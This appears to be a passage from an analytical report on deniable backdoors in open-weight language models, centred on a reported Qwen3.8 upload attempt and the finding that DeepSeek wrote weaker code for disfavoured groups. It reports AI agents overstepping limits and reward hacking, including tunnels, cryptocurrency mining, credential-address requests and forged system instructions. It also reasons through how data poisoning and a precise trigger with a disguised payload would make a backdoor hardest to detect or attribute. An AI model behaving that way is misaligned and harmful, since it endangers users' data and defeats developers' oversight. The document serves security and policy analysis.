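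All of these inputs are guesses, and reasonable estimates of any of them could differ by a factor of several. Someone who expects detection tools to improve slowly and victims to miss the cause might put $d$ at 0.1 percent, while someone who expects routine scanning of old models within a few years might put it at 10 percent or more. This gives a range of roughly 0.1 to 10 percent for narrow payloads, and most of the uncertainty is about tools that don't exist yet. The top of the range is just above the 9 percent at which planting the narrow backdoor in the worked example stopped being worthwhile.

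## How planted behavior could pass as an accident or a third party's work

The chance of firm blame, $a$, depends on whether a guilty developer can offer the same explanations as an innocent one. The Qwen model that Cohere caught trying to send a file to Beijing in October 2026 is the best public example of how hard it can be to tell them apart.

### The Qwen incident

On October 23, Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba had released in August as a preview of its next design. Cohere was using a benchmark from Microsoft that measures how well agents handle security analysts' work, and this task called for a rule that would detect malicious file downloads. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, and read its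 network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket (a rented online folder) and checked whether the upload had worked.

The upload failed because Cohere was running the agent in a sandbox with no internet connection. Cohere says that on a programmer's laptop, the request would have reached the server before anyone noticed. The Indian Express reported that the string was only placeholder text.

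Just before the attempt, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* highlights this mismatch. It looks like concealment, but a model generates its written reasoning in the same way as the rest of its text, and its next action doesn't have to match. IBTimes UK reports that one researcher, who was skeptical at first, studied Cohere's records and found no evidence that Qwen was deliberately hiding its intent.

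Cohere saw the behavior in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and when it reran the prompt, the model wrote a correct detection rule. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million agent actions a week could still have up to 100 such attempts.

To look for a cause, Cohere gave the model the start of the model's own network command and had it complete the command hundreds of times. In 23 to 36 percent of the completions, the model used an address from which servers on the big American cloud platforms fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent. The share naming a server on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 percent, and the most common of these servers was an Alibaba file service.

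Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model toward the behavior instead of measuring how often it occurred naturally. The difference is easy to see if the overall rate is split into two parts:

$$P(\text{address}) = P(\text{command}) \times P(\text{address} \mid \text{command})$$

Cohere's completion tests measured only how often the model chose the suspicious address after Cohere had typed the start of the command. If the model started such a command on its own in 1 of every 10,000 calls, a 30 percent chance of choosing that address would mean 3 cases in 100,000 calls. The percentages also depend heavily on what Cohere typed, since adding one option multiplied the share of watchlist servers by 46. These objections don't apply to the original upload, which Cohere says happened without its typing any part of the command. Cohere later published the raw records and a script for reproducing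 the behavior.

### Why reviewers suspected an accident

Other security companies reproduced Cohere's findings. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports in his newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that none of them ruled out a backdoor but each thought an accident more likely. Zenity Labs, which studies the security of AI agents, found that the model's related requests to an Alibaba server in Singapore began with the Qwen3.8 family, but it could not find a clear trigger. Vals AI, which evaluates models, noted a high rate of hallucination in the Singapore requests, with the model often acting on things it had made up.

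The missing trigger is good evidence against a well-made backdoor, but not against a clumsy one. A spy would not want a model to contact Beijing at random during a public benchmark, because that risks exposure without reaching a target. The placeholder text is also evidence against a backdoor, since nobody gains anything by stealing it. But a thief might send a test string to check a connection before sending real files, and a backdoor with an imprecise trigger could sometimes fire in the wrong place.

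Cohere had a commercial interest in the story. It sells models that businesses and governments can run under their own control, which it markets as "sovereign AI", so it competes directly with free models such as Qwen. It also plans to acquire AISLE, the security company that described the Linux kernel experiment. These interests are a good reason to read Cohere's framing cautiously, but they matter less for the basic facts now that other companies have reproduced the behavior.

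CNA reported that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment when the story appeared. The company does not seem to have given a detailed public explanation since. It is also unclear whether the incident hurt Alibaba, since its shares were already falling for other reasons.

### Leftovers from training

Most reviewers preferred an explanation based on how developers train agents. Developers put a model in thousands of simulated work environments and reward it for finishing tasks. If many of those environments stored results on Alibaba's cloud, the model could learn that uploading a file there is a normal part of a job. It might then occasionally upload a file from a customer's machine, where doing so makes no sense. An engineer setting up such an environment would probably send a test string to check the connection, which is close to what Qwen did.

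Alibaba had already published an account of much stranger accidental behavior. In late 2025 one of its teams released a technical report on ROME, an agent model for programming and other computer tasks. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or a break-in. It then compared the alarm times with the training records and found that the agent's own commands had caused the traffic.

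In one case ROME had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that can let an outside computer reach a machine behind a firewall. It had also used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt had included instructions to do either, and the team concluded that both were side effects of rewarding the agent for completing tasks. Outsiders have only Alibaba's account of this. Still, if a customer had found a released Qwen model opening a tunnel to an unknown address, many people would have assumed it was espionage.

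In an earlier issue of his newsletter, Colville collected other developers' reports of agents using networks in unexpected ways, taken from technical papers that Chinese labs published in 2026. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all reported agents that used the network access in their test environments to look for answers elsewhere, including on the code-sharing site GitHub. DeepSeek's agent also tried to forge official system instructions. When the American startup Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to some websites, the model went straight to GitHub.

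Researchers call these shortcuts reward hacking, because the agent earns its reward without doing the task as intended. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in a June paper that training a model long enough toward an imperfect goal inevitably produces such behavior. A developer accused of planting a backdoor could quote that paper and point to similar behavior in its competitors' models.

Reward hacking doesn't explain the Beijing upload very well, however. An agent that searches GitHub may find the answer to its task, but uploading a test string doesn't help it write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. A habit left over from training explains the upload better. Training for one purpose can also change behavior in unrelated areas, as some researchers suspect happened with DeepSeek's code for disfavored groups. A developer accused over flawed code would therefore have another innocent explanation.

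### Blaming an outsider

A developer could also admit that someone planted the behavior but blame an outsider for poisoning the training data. The best support for this defense is the study of 250 poisoned documents that Anthropic and two British institutes published in October 2025. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model generated normal text until the trigger appeared and gibberish afterward.

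In one set of experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor even the largest model, while 100 didn't work reliably. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016 percent of its training data. Anyone can put 250 pages on the internet, so a developer could plausibly say that a stranger had planted them and that its filters had missed them.

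The experiment falls well short of showing that a stranger could have planted something like the Qwen upload. Gibberish is a simple payload, and the researchers said they didn't know whether the result would hold for larger models or for more complex behavior, such as writing flawed code. A real attacker would also have to get the documents into the developer's training data, and the behavior would have to survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a working agent.

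Outsiders could also influence a model through its agent training, because developers often build practice tasks from public software projects. Someone who tampered with enough of those projects might teach the model a bad habit. But the developer chooses the projects and runs the tasks, so it would usually have records that could confirm or refute a claim that an outsider was responsible.

The address that a model contacts is weaker evidence of who is responsible than it seems. Alibaba Cloud rents storage to the public, so a bucket in Beijing could belong to Alibaba, one of its customers, or someone who wanted to make Alibaba look guilty. A developer that was stealing data could also rent a server in another country under a false name.

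Blaming a tampered copy would work less well. Anyone can compare a suspicious copy with the developer's official release by calculating a checksum for each, a short number that changes if the file changes. If the checksums match and the copy has a working backdoor, the backdoor was already in the model when the developer released it. The developer would then have to blame poisoned training data or one of its own employees.

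### What would point to intent

Anyone with the weights can examine some of the evidence that could distinguish an accident from a backdoor, but the developer holds the most decisive records.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What is known about Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| A precise trigger | Anyone with the weights can search for one | Zenity Labs found no clear trigger for the Singapore requests |
| A payload useful to an attacker | Whoever sees it fire | A test string, plus requests for access keys when Cohere started the command |
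| Ownership of the storage bucket | Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba has given no public explanation |
| Training data and logs | Alibaba | Alibaba has not published them |
| Testimony about orders | Employees, and perhaps officials | No whistleblower has come forward publicly |
| The same behavior in other releases | Anyone with the weights | The Singapore requests began with Qwen3.8 |

How much a finding matters depends on how much likelier it would be if someone had planted the behavior than if it were an accident. Bayes' rule expresses this for a piece of evidence $E$:

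$$\frac{P(\text{planted} \mid E)}{P(\text{accident} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{accident})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{planted})}{P(E \mid \text{accident})}$$

A precise trigger is much stronger evidence of planting than a suspicious upload address. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 1 in 100 strange behaviors is planted, an upload to the developer's own cloud might be twice as likely when the behavior is planted as when it isn't, which would raise the probability of planting only to about 2 percent. A payload that activates only when one company's secret product name appears might be 1,000 times as likely, which would raise the probability to about 91 percent.

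The 91 percent figure is only the probability that somebody planted the behavior. If there is a 60 percent chance that the culprit was the developer's management rather than an outsider or a rogue employee, the probability that management did it is about 55 percent. A careful government might not impose a severe penalty on those odds.

It can be hard to judge whether a behavior would help an attacker. Cloud access keys are valuable to a thief, but plenty of ordinary cloud software requests them from the same address that Qwen used. Requesting the keys also isn't the same as sending them to someone. In another of Cohere's tests, the model lacked the administrator rights to create a disk in memory and used a Linux trick to get around the restriction. Either an intruder or an agent that had learned to get past obstacles might do that.

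Training records could nearly settle whether the behavior was planted. Few people would still suspect a backdoor if the records contained thousands of practice runs uploading test strings to the same Beijing bucket, but Alibaba would have a lot to explain if they contained a small set of examples pairing a particular company's files with uploads. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), Cohere acknowledges in its post that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can say which explanation is right.

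Employees could reveal facts missing from the records, such as who asked for a batch of data and why. But Colville notes that many Chinese labs have no whistleblower policy. Under rules from 2025, companies in China must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but they don't have to tell the public. US law has no general requirement to tell the public either. If the Chinese state had ordered the backdoor, the company would be reporting it to the same government.

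If Alibaba continues to publish weights, it can't withhold the evidence that later releases provide. Behavior that began with Qwen3.8 is consistent with either a change in the training environments or a decision to start planting something. Alibaba now knows about the problem, and an innocent developer would presumably clean up those environments. If a future Qwen model contacted the same bucket, carelessness would be a less convincing explanation. A clean release would be much weaker evidence, because a guilty developer would also have good reason to stop.

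### What it costs to look innocent

A developer that wants a deniable backdoor faces a trade-off in how precise to make the trigger. A precise trigger keeps the backdoor hidden from everyone but the target, but is hard to explain away if somebody finds it. A loose one looks more like an accident, but more people will see it activate, and it may fail when the target uses the model.

The expected-loss formula can roughly quantify this. Suppose being firmly blamed would cost the developer \$20 billion and being only suspected would cost \$2 billion. The probabilities in this table are invented.

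| Design | Chance of discovery, $d$ | Chance of firm blame, $a$ | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise trigger, obvious theft of files | 0.02 | 0.7 | \$292 million |
| Loose trigger, looks like a training artifact | 0.3 | 0.1 | \$1.14 billion |
| Precise trigger, ordinary-looking code flaw | 0.01 | 0.1 | \$38 million |

On these figures, making the trigger loose enough to look accidental nearly quadruples the developer's expected loss. The developer does far better by keeping the trigger precise and disguising the payload. Deniability therefore helps most with backdoors that produce flawed code, which are also among the hardest to discover.

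The disguise has limits. If someone found the trigger and showed that the flaw appeared far more often for one company than for others, the chance of firm blame would rise above 10 percent. An ordinary-looking flaw may also be less useful to the attacker, who has to find it in the finished product and exploit it before a programmer fixes it.

### Punishment without proof

Customers and governments can drop a supplier on suspicion alone, as they did with Kaspersky and Huawei. A good cover story may therefore protect a guilty developer less than the low values of $a$ suggest.

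How much protection is left depends on the gap between the loss from firm blame and the loss from suspicion alone. In the example above, that gap is \$18 billion. If suspicion alone cost \$15 billion, the gap would shrink to \$5 billion, and the expected loss from the disguised code flaw would rise from \$38 million to \$155 million. That is still small next to the value of a successful operation against a major target.

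The Qwen incident gives little support to the idea that customers punish developers on suspicion. Outside researchers proposed an innocent explanation almost immediately, and even Cohere's leadership only advised companies to treat open-weight models like any other program from the internet, without calling for full regulation. A customer who follows that advice will restrict what the model can access but may well keep using it. Moonshot's sales also kept growing while American officials and companies were accusing it of misconduct.

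Governments are more willing to act without proof, but their penalties may have little to do with whether a developer planted anything. The US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products about a week before Cohere published its findings, so the order can't have been a response to the Qwen upload.

Accidents also weaken the deterrent because they happen to honest developers too. Suppose an honest developer has a 20 percent chance that outsiders will find an alarming training artifact in its model, and the resulting suspicion would cost it \$2 billion. Its expected loss is \$400 million. If a well-disguised backdoor raised the chance of such a scandal to 21 percent, planting it would add only \$20 million to that expected loss. The counterargument is right that suspicion can harm developers without proof, but much of that harm falls on innocent and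 guilty developers alike.

### Why honest developers can't clear themselves

If the Qwen upload was an accident, Alibaba has no easy way to prove it. It could show that the bucket belongs to its training team and publish the practice tasks that taught the model to use it. That would explain this behavior but not rule out others. Critics could also say that Alibaba had released records selectively or altered them.

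Retraining the model without the suspicious tasks would be a more convincing test. If the uploads stopped, the tasks had probably caused them. But retraining a large model would be expensive, and it wouldn't establish whether somebody had designed the tasks to produce the uploads. Publishing all the training data would help outsiders more than any partial release, but it could expose trade secrets and invite copyright claims.

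A Chinese developer may not be free to explain itself fully. Z.ai used to keep a public list of software security holes that its GLM-5.3 model had found, all of which it said were already public. It later took the list down, and now says on its site that future findings will appear through state databases. Colville takes this as a sign that even a lab that wants to disclose information needs the government's permission. If Alibaba says nothing, foreign customers can't tell whether it has something to hide, is protecting trade secrets, or has instructions to stay quiet.

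A developer could make its denials more believable by giving an independent auditor sealed copies of its training records at each release, so that nobody could accuse it of rewriting them later. Customers would have some reason to trust a company that accepted this arrangement, because it would be dangerous for a developer that planned to plant backdoors. Foreign customers would have to trust the auditor, and Beijing would have to allow the auditor to hold the records.

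## How the finding of weaker DeepSeek code for disfavored groups was received

A year before the Qwen upload, DeepSeek came under suspicion for another behavior that could have been an accident. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek, a popular Chinese model, wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or other subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. News of this apparent hidden flaw reached customers, journalists and legislators around the world, and their reactions give some idea of how such a discovery harms a developer.

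### The September press account

CrowdStrike first shared its results with the Washington Post, which published them on September 16, 2025. The company had sent DeepSeek nearly identical requests for programs, changing the region or group that would use them. The extract in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* gives a flaw rate of 22.8 percent for programs that run industrial control systems, and 42.1 percent when the request said that the Islamic State would run the systems.

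Requests for Tibet, Taiwan and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, were "somewhat more apt" to produce poor code, but the extract gives no rates for them. The most striking number is for the Islamic State, a terrorist group that almost any developer would want its model to avoid helping, so it provides little evidence about the role of Chinese politics. The refusals are better evidence because Western models had no problem with Falun Gong, while DeepSeek rejected 45 percent of the Falun Gong requests and 61 percent of the Islamic State ones, according to CrowdStrike.

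Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, and other experts suggested three explanations. DeepSeek might be sabotaging its answers on government orders. Its training data might contain worse code from places like Tibet than from the United States. Or the model might have inferred, without instruction, that a rebellious region should get bad code. The Tom's Hardware article *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* adds that projects for American clients got the most secure code, which could mean DeepSeek was trying harder to win that market.

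### What the November study measured

On November 20 CrowdStrike published its own account, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It covers DeepSeek-R1, the 671-billion-parameter model released that January. CrowdStrike tested the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not have affected the results. The study does not include the 22.8 and 42.1 percent figures from September.

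CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Each prompt opened with the line "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", to which CrowdStrike added phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". It tried 121 versions of this line and ran every task five times with each:

$$50 \times 121 \times 5 = 30{,}250 \text{ prompts}$$

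With nothing added, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. When the line said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of "almost 50%", but it is a relative increase, and a generously rounded one:

$$\frac{27.2 - 19}{19} \approx 43\%$$

In absolute terms the rise is 8.2 percentage points, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred.

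Another language model scored the programs from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike employee also scored 85 randomly chosen answers, and compared with those scores, the model was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random scoring errors would tend to shrink a real difference between prompts, not create one. Bias is a bigger worry, because the code may reveal who it is for, and the model might have scored a Uyghur group's program more harshly. CrowdStrike doesn't describe any step to prevent this, and 85 answers are too few to check for it across 121 versions of the prompt.

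The number of comparisons is also a problem. Even if none of the added phrases had any effect, about six of the 120 comparisons would look statistically significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. CrowdStrike reports significant results for several phrases but does not mention correcting for this. Each version of the prompt received 250 answers, and a simple test on the Tibet figure gives a p-value of about 0.03. That would be significant if it were the only comparison, but the strictest common correction for 120 comparisons requires a value below about 0.0004.

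If all the prompts that mention Tibet consistently produced worse code, the result would be much harder to attribute to chance. CrowdStrike says mentions of Tibet, Falun Gong and Uyghurs led to significantly less secure code, but it gives an exact rate only for the control system. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking and assumed the unpublished rates were less dramatic.

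In a follow-up experiment, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community, in a prompt containing several of the triggers it had already identified. The site had a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but R1 never added the code that checks who is logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. Every repetition produced a site with severe flaws. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't report how many sites it generated, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

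### Emergent misalignment as an explanation

CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It preferred an explanation based on Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training R1 to follow those rules may have given it negative associations with words like "Uyghurs", which may in turn have made its code worse.

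CrowdStrike suggested the weaker code could be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. The term comes from a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

This kind of behavior can also have a trigger that nobody chose. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless examples. The model seemed normal in standard tests with every mixture. But it gave more bad answers when the prompt set it up as a coding assistant, and the rate rose with the share of insecure code in the mixture.

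In that experiment, however, bad code led to bad answers, whereas CrowdStrike's hypothesis is that political training led R1 to write bad code. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) supports the first part of that hypothesis. It identifies an internal pattern in a DeepSeek-R1 model, and another in Qwen3, and links both to alignment with the Chinese government. But it tests the patterns' effect only on 30 political questions, not on programming.

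There may also be a less political explanation. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models write more vulnerable code as prompts become less clear, complete and consistent. A reference to Tibet in a request for a payment program might weaken the code simply because it is irrelevant. If so, an equally irrelevant phrase such as "for a healthcare provider" should also weaken it somewhat. CrowdStrike tested that phrase, so publishing all 121 rates would help show whether this explanation is right.

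Chance alone can produce large gaps between prompts. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) describes 16,117 programs that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote for users with different demographic backgrounds. The researchers found no systematic effect on security, but a code scanner flagged between 34 and 71 problems per type of user, compared with 48 for a neutral user. If each type of user submitted about the same number of requests, someone who picked only the worst result could also have reported a rise of almost 50 percent in flagged problems.

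### Attempts to repeat the result

At least one group tried to reproduce the R1 finding and failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes four approaches by researchers in MATS, an AI safety training program. They tried two of CrowdStrike's main triggers on 20 tasks, with five runs each, and saw no noticeable difference from a control. The result was the same with simpler yes-or-no scoring and on 282 tasks from a public test set that an ordinary code scanner can grade. R1 also solved general programming problems normally when the prompt contained the triggers.

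This failure is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than it looks. With 100 answers per trigger, a study would have only about a 28 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent, and it would need roughly 400 per trigger for an 80 percent chance. The researchers also rated 85 percent of R1's programs as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. They said that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design.

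Booz Allen, a consulting firm that wants Chinese models out of American software, ran a broader test in May 2026. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) describes more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model. The results below compare a prompt that named no customer with one that said the code was for a US federal agency. The refusal rates come from Help Net Security and cover government tasks that Beijing would oppose.

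| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, including the American one. Kimi refused almost a third of the sensitive tasks, so it should have shown some sign of the effect if Chinese political training reliably produced worse code for Americans. DeepSeek's newer model barely changed.

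The 130 percent figure for Qwen3-Coder may rest on very few programs. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports 3,389 test runs, but the firm scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That would be fewer than eight per combination if they were spread evenly over the five models and 27 versions of the prompt. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, so the important comparisons probably had more scored runs, but its charts have no error bars. The appendix also claims that every Chinese model refused the China-related tasks "in all cases", which seems inconsistent with DeepSeek's refusal rate of 8 percent.

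Booz Allen found no backdoors and says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. The flaws may not have come from the weights. The report lists locally hosted models among its test conditions, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online, where a hosted service can add hidden instructions or filters.

Hosting can affect how a model answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that answers from the public version of DeepSeek-R1 differed from those of mostly Western models on a set of 100 China-related questions, while answers from a version hosted on Amazon's cloud did not. That test covered political answers, not code, but it is a good reason to run code-quality experiments on downloaded weights.

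*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports a test of a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder. Luria's company, Hirundo, had the model build the same web service 190 times for a US defense contractor and 190 times for a Chinese one, then attacked every working copy. The attacks succeeded against 70 percent of the American contractor's services and 59 percent of the Chinese contractor's, according to *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026). This is stronger evidence than having another model rate the code, because each flaw was counted only if an attack on it succeeded.

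The gap is also much smaller than Booz Allen's. The American contractor was 19 percent more likely than the Chinese one to receive a hackable service. That comparison alone can't show whether the model gave the American contractor worse code than usual or the Chinese contractor better code. In a smaller test with a request for secure code in the prompt, the American contractor's services were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than those for neutral customers.

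Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's pro-government political answers, and the gaps disappeared. This is some of the best support for CrowdStrike's theory, since a change aimed at politics also changed the code, but it isn't conclusive. Altering the weights could also have weakened a deliberate backdoor, and with 190 services per customer, an 11-point gap can shrink a lot by chance.

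All three companies had a commercial interest in their results. Booz Allen sells AI testing, CrowdStrike sells security software and ends its study with an offer of a free trial, and Hirundo sells the service that removed the gap. They were open about their products and described their tests in some detail, so their measurements deserve to be taken seriously, though the way they presented them calls for more caution.

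### Kill switches and sabotage

CrowdStrike introduced the phrase "intrinsic kill switch" to describe R1's refusals, not the insecure code. R1 would sometimes write out a full plan for a Falun Gong program in its reasoning and then reply that it couldn't help. The phrase makes a refusal sound more sinister than it is, because a user can see a refusal and switch to another model.

Several news outlets conflated the two behaviors. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* used "killswitch" in its headline and reported the Tibet increase as over 50 percent. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reported that half of all politically sensitive prompts led to a refusal, although the 45 percent figure applied only to Falun Gong.

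VentureBeat made the strongest claims. It said political words turned code "into a backdoor" and wrote of the censorship, "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it." It also claimed that the flaws in the Uyghur website vanished when CrowdStrike made the request neutral, but CrowdStrike had found flaws in the neutral websites too. By contrast, heise's *DeepSeek-R1 Generates Insecure Code with Politically Sensitive Terms* reported that CrowdStrike suspected an unintended association.

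The companies' publicity sometimes went beyond their evidence. In a press release headline, Booz Allen (2026) said that Chinese models had "produced and obfuscated" vulnerable code, which suggests intent that Booz Allen said in its report it could not prove. Luria called the earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", even though CrowdStrike had thought deliberate training unlikely and Booz Allen had found no backdoors.

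Independent experts were more skeptical that the effect was intentional. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that Booz Allen's prompts were unnatural and that it hadn't published enough evidence to support its claims about the cause. Lennart Heim, who studies AI and semiconductors, found the report credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that developers had deliberately planted these triggers. He expected the effect to be small in practice.

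Heim also described how the problem could affect people who never tell a model whom they work for. Coding agents read existing files, many of which begin with a license notice naming the owner. If a model does write worse code for certain organizations, the notice could be enough to trigger it.

### What the finding cost DeepSeek

DeepSeek did not answer the Washington Post's request for comment in September 2025, and the developers of all four Chinese models ignored Fox News the following year. Silence was probably a reasonable commercial choice. Releasing its training records would have drawn attention to DeepSeek's political training, which Chinese law requires and Western customers dislike.

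It isn't known whether any customers left DeepSeek because of the study. The finding didn't ruin the company, which raised billions of dollars in June 2026 and had a large share of use on OpenRouter that August. But DeepSeek might have grown faster without it, and a loss of a few percent would be easy to miss amid new models and price cuts.

Even if DeepSeek had measurably lost customers that winter, it would have been hard to attribute the loss to CrowdStrike's work, because those customers could have left for one or more other reasons. VentureBeat lists four other complaints from the same year. The security firm Wiz found an exposed DeepSeek database, and another firm, NowSecure, found vulnerabilities in its iPhone app. Cisco broke through the model's safeguards in every attempt, and a US government institute found DeepSeek 12 times more susceptible to attacks that hijack an AI agent. Customers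 also had long-standing concerns about censorship and about sending data to China.

The finding's effect on government policy is also hard to judge. Within a week of the November study, the Washington think tank FDD (2025) linked the finding to threats of foreign influence and cyber espionage. Congressman Darin LaHood said it showed that the Chinese Communist Party would "use any tool at its disposal" against American security. But LaHood had already sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and Australia, South Korea and Taiwan had already adopted similar bans, as Uren points out. The Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek's products came roughly a year later, after many other disputes. CrowdStrike's finding gave supporters of a ban a new argument, but there is little sign that it changed anyone's mind.

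Booz Allen's report had a similar reception. Senator Tom Cotton told Fox News that the government should not buy software from companies that use Chinese coding tools. In April 2026, before Booz Allen ran its tests, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP had opened an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. In November they concluded that these models were already widely used across the American economy, which they attributed to low cost, easy customization and strong performance (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

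Chinese models kept gaining American users in the weeks after Booz Allen's report. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* describes the rapid rise of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, in July 2026. Hugging Face had used it to investigate a break-in after leading American models refused to help. Booz Allen had not tested Zhipu's models, so the rise of GLM-5.2 doesn't show whether Qwen or MiniMax lost customers, but it does suggest that the report had not turned buyers against Chinese models in general.

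The episode provides some evidence about the loss from suspicion, $S$, but almost none about the loss from firm blame, $L$, because CrowdStrike itself offered an innocent explanation and no later test established intent. Even the evidence about $S$ is seriously limited, because the people who received the worst code were not DeepSeek's main customers. Uren told readers that they should be fine with DeepSeek if they didn't mention Tibet or other sensitive topics. A bank in Ohio could believe the whole study and still see no danger to itself, but it would probably react very differently to proof that the model wrote worse code for American banks.

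CrowdStrike found the triggers by testing the subjects that anyone suspicious of a Chinese model would try first. Its 121 prompts would have missed a flaw triggered by the name of one obscure supplier.

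## What changes if the state compels cooperation

The calculations so far assume that a developer can leave a backdoor out without being punished. If a Chinese intelligence agency orders the backdoor, refusing could lead to punishment, such as a fine or a blocked stock listing. $R$ is the developer's expected cost from that punishment.

A developer that refuses ends up with $-R$. If it complies, its average payoff is the same as before, $B - d[aL + (1-a)S]$. It therefore does better by complying when

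$$B + R > d \times [a \times L + (1-a) \times S]$$

In the worked example, the broad payload was worth \$1 billion and had an expected loss of \$15.4 billion, so a developer free to choose would refuse. An $R$ of \$20 billion, also an invented figure, reverses the decision. The agency would presumably get most of the benefit, but $R$ would outweigh the loss even if the company gained nothing.

The narrow payload requires far less pressure. Its expected loss was \$116 million, so a 1 percent chance of a \$20 billion punishment ($R$ = \$200 million) would outweigh it. For the broad payload, the developer would have to think the same punishment at least 72 percent likely, even counting the \$1 billion benefit.

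Foreign customers would still leave if a backdoor were discovered. But a state agency now decides whether to insert one, while the developer's shareholders bear the loss. The state has its own interest in keeping foreigners' trust in Chinese models, though a single agency may give that little weight.

### What the intelligence law requires

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires people to help the country's intelligence agencies. The FCC, the US telecoms regulator, points out in its 2020 order against Huawei that the article covers every organization and citizen and also requires them to protect the secrets of intelligence work.

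Two other articles of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) give the agencies specific powers. Article 14 lets them require "necessary support, assistance and cooperation" from organizations and citizens. Article 17 lets their staff requisition communication tools and buildings, which they must later return and pay for.

None of these articles mentions sabotaging a product or defines which help is "necessary". In *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) called the new obligations ill-defined and open-ended and described the law as a shift from defense to offense. An early draft explicitly listed companies among those it covered, but the final text lists only "organizations". In *Kinas underrättelselag*, Carlsson (2025) thinks the drafters chose the broader word so that nobody could claim an exemption.

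The law's own penalties are light. Under Article 28, someone who obstructs intelligence work faces dismissal, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, unless the obstruction amounts to a crime. Detention would frighten an engineer, but it is minor compared with the billions that Alibaba or Moonshot could lose in a scandal. Most of $R$ would therefore have to come from criminal charges or pressure outside this law.

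Article 25 could reduce the developer's expected loss, because it provides for compensation to organizations that lose property by helping the agencies. If the state reimbursed 80 percent of what a scandal cost the developer, the expected loss from the broad payload would fall from \$15.4 billion to about \$3.1 billion. But it's unclear whether "property" includes lost foreign sales or a fall in the share price. A visible payment would also look like an admission that the company had cooperated, so the company could hardly count on getting one.

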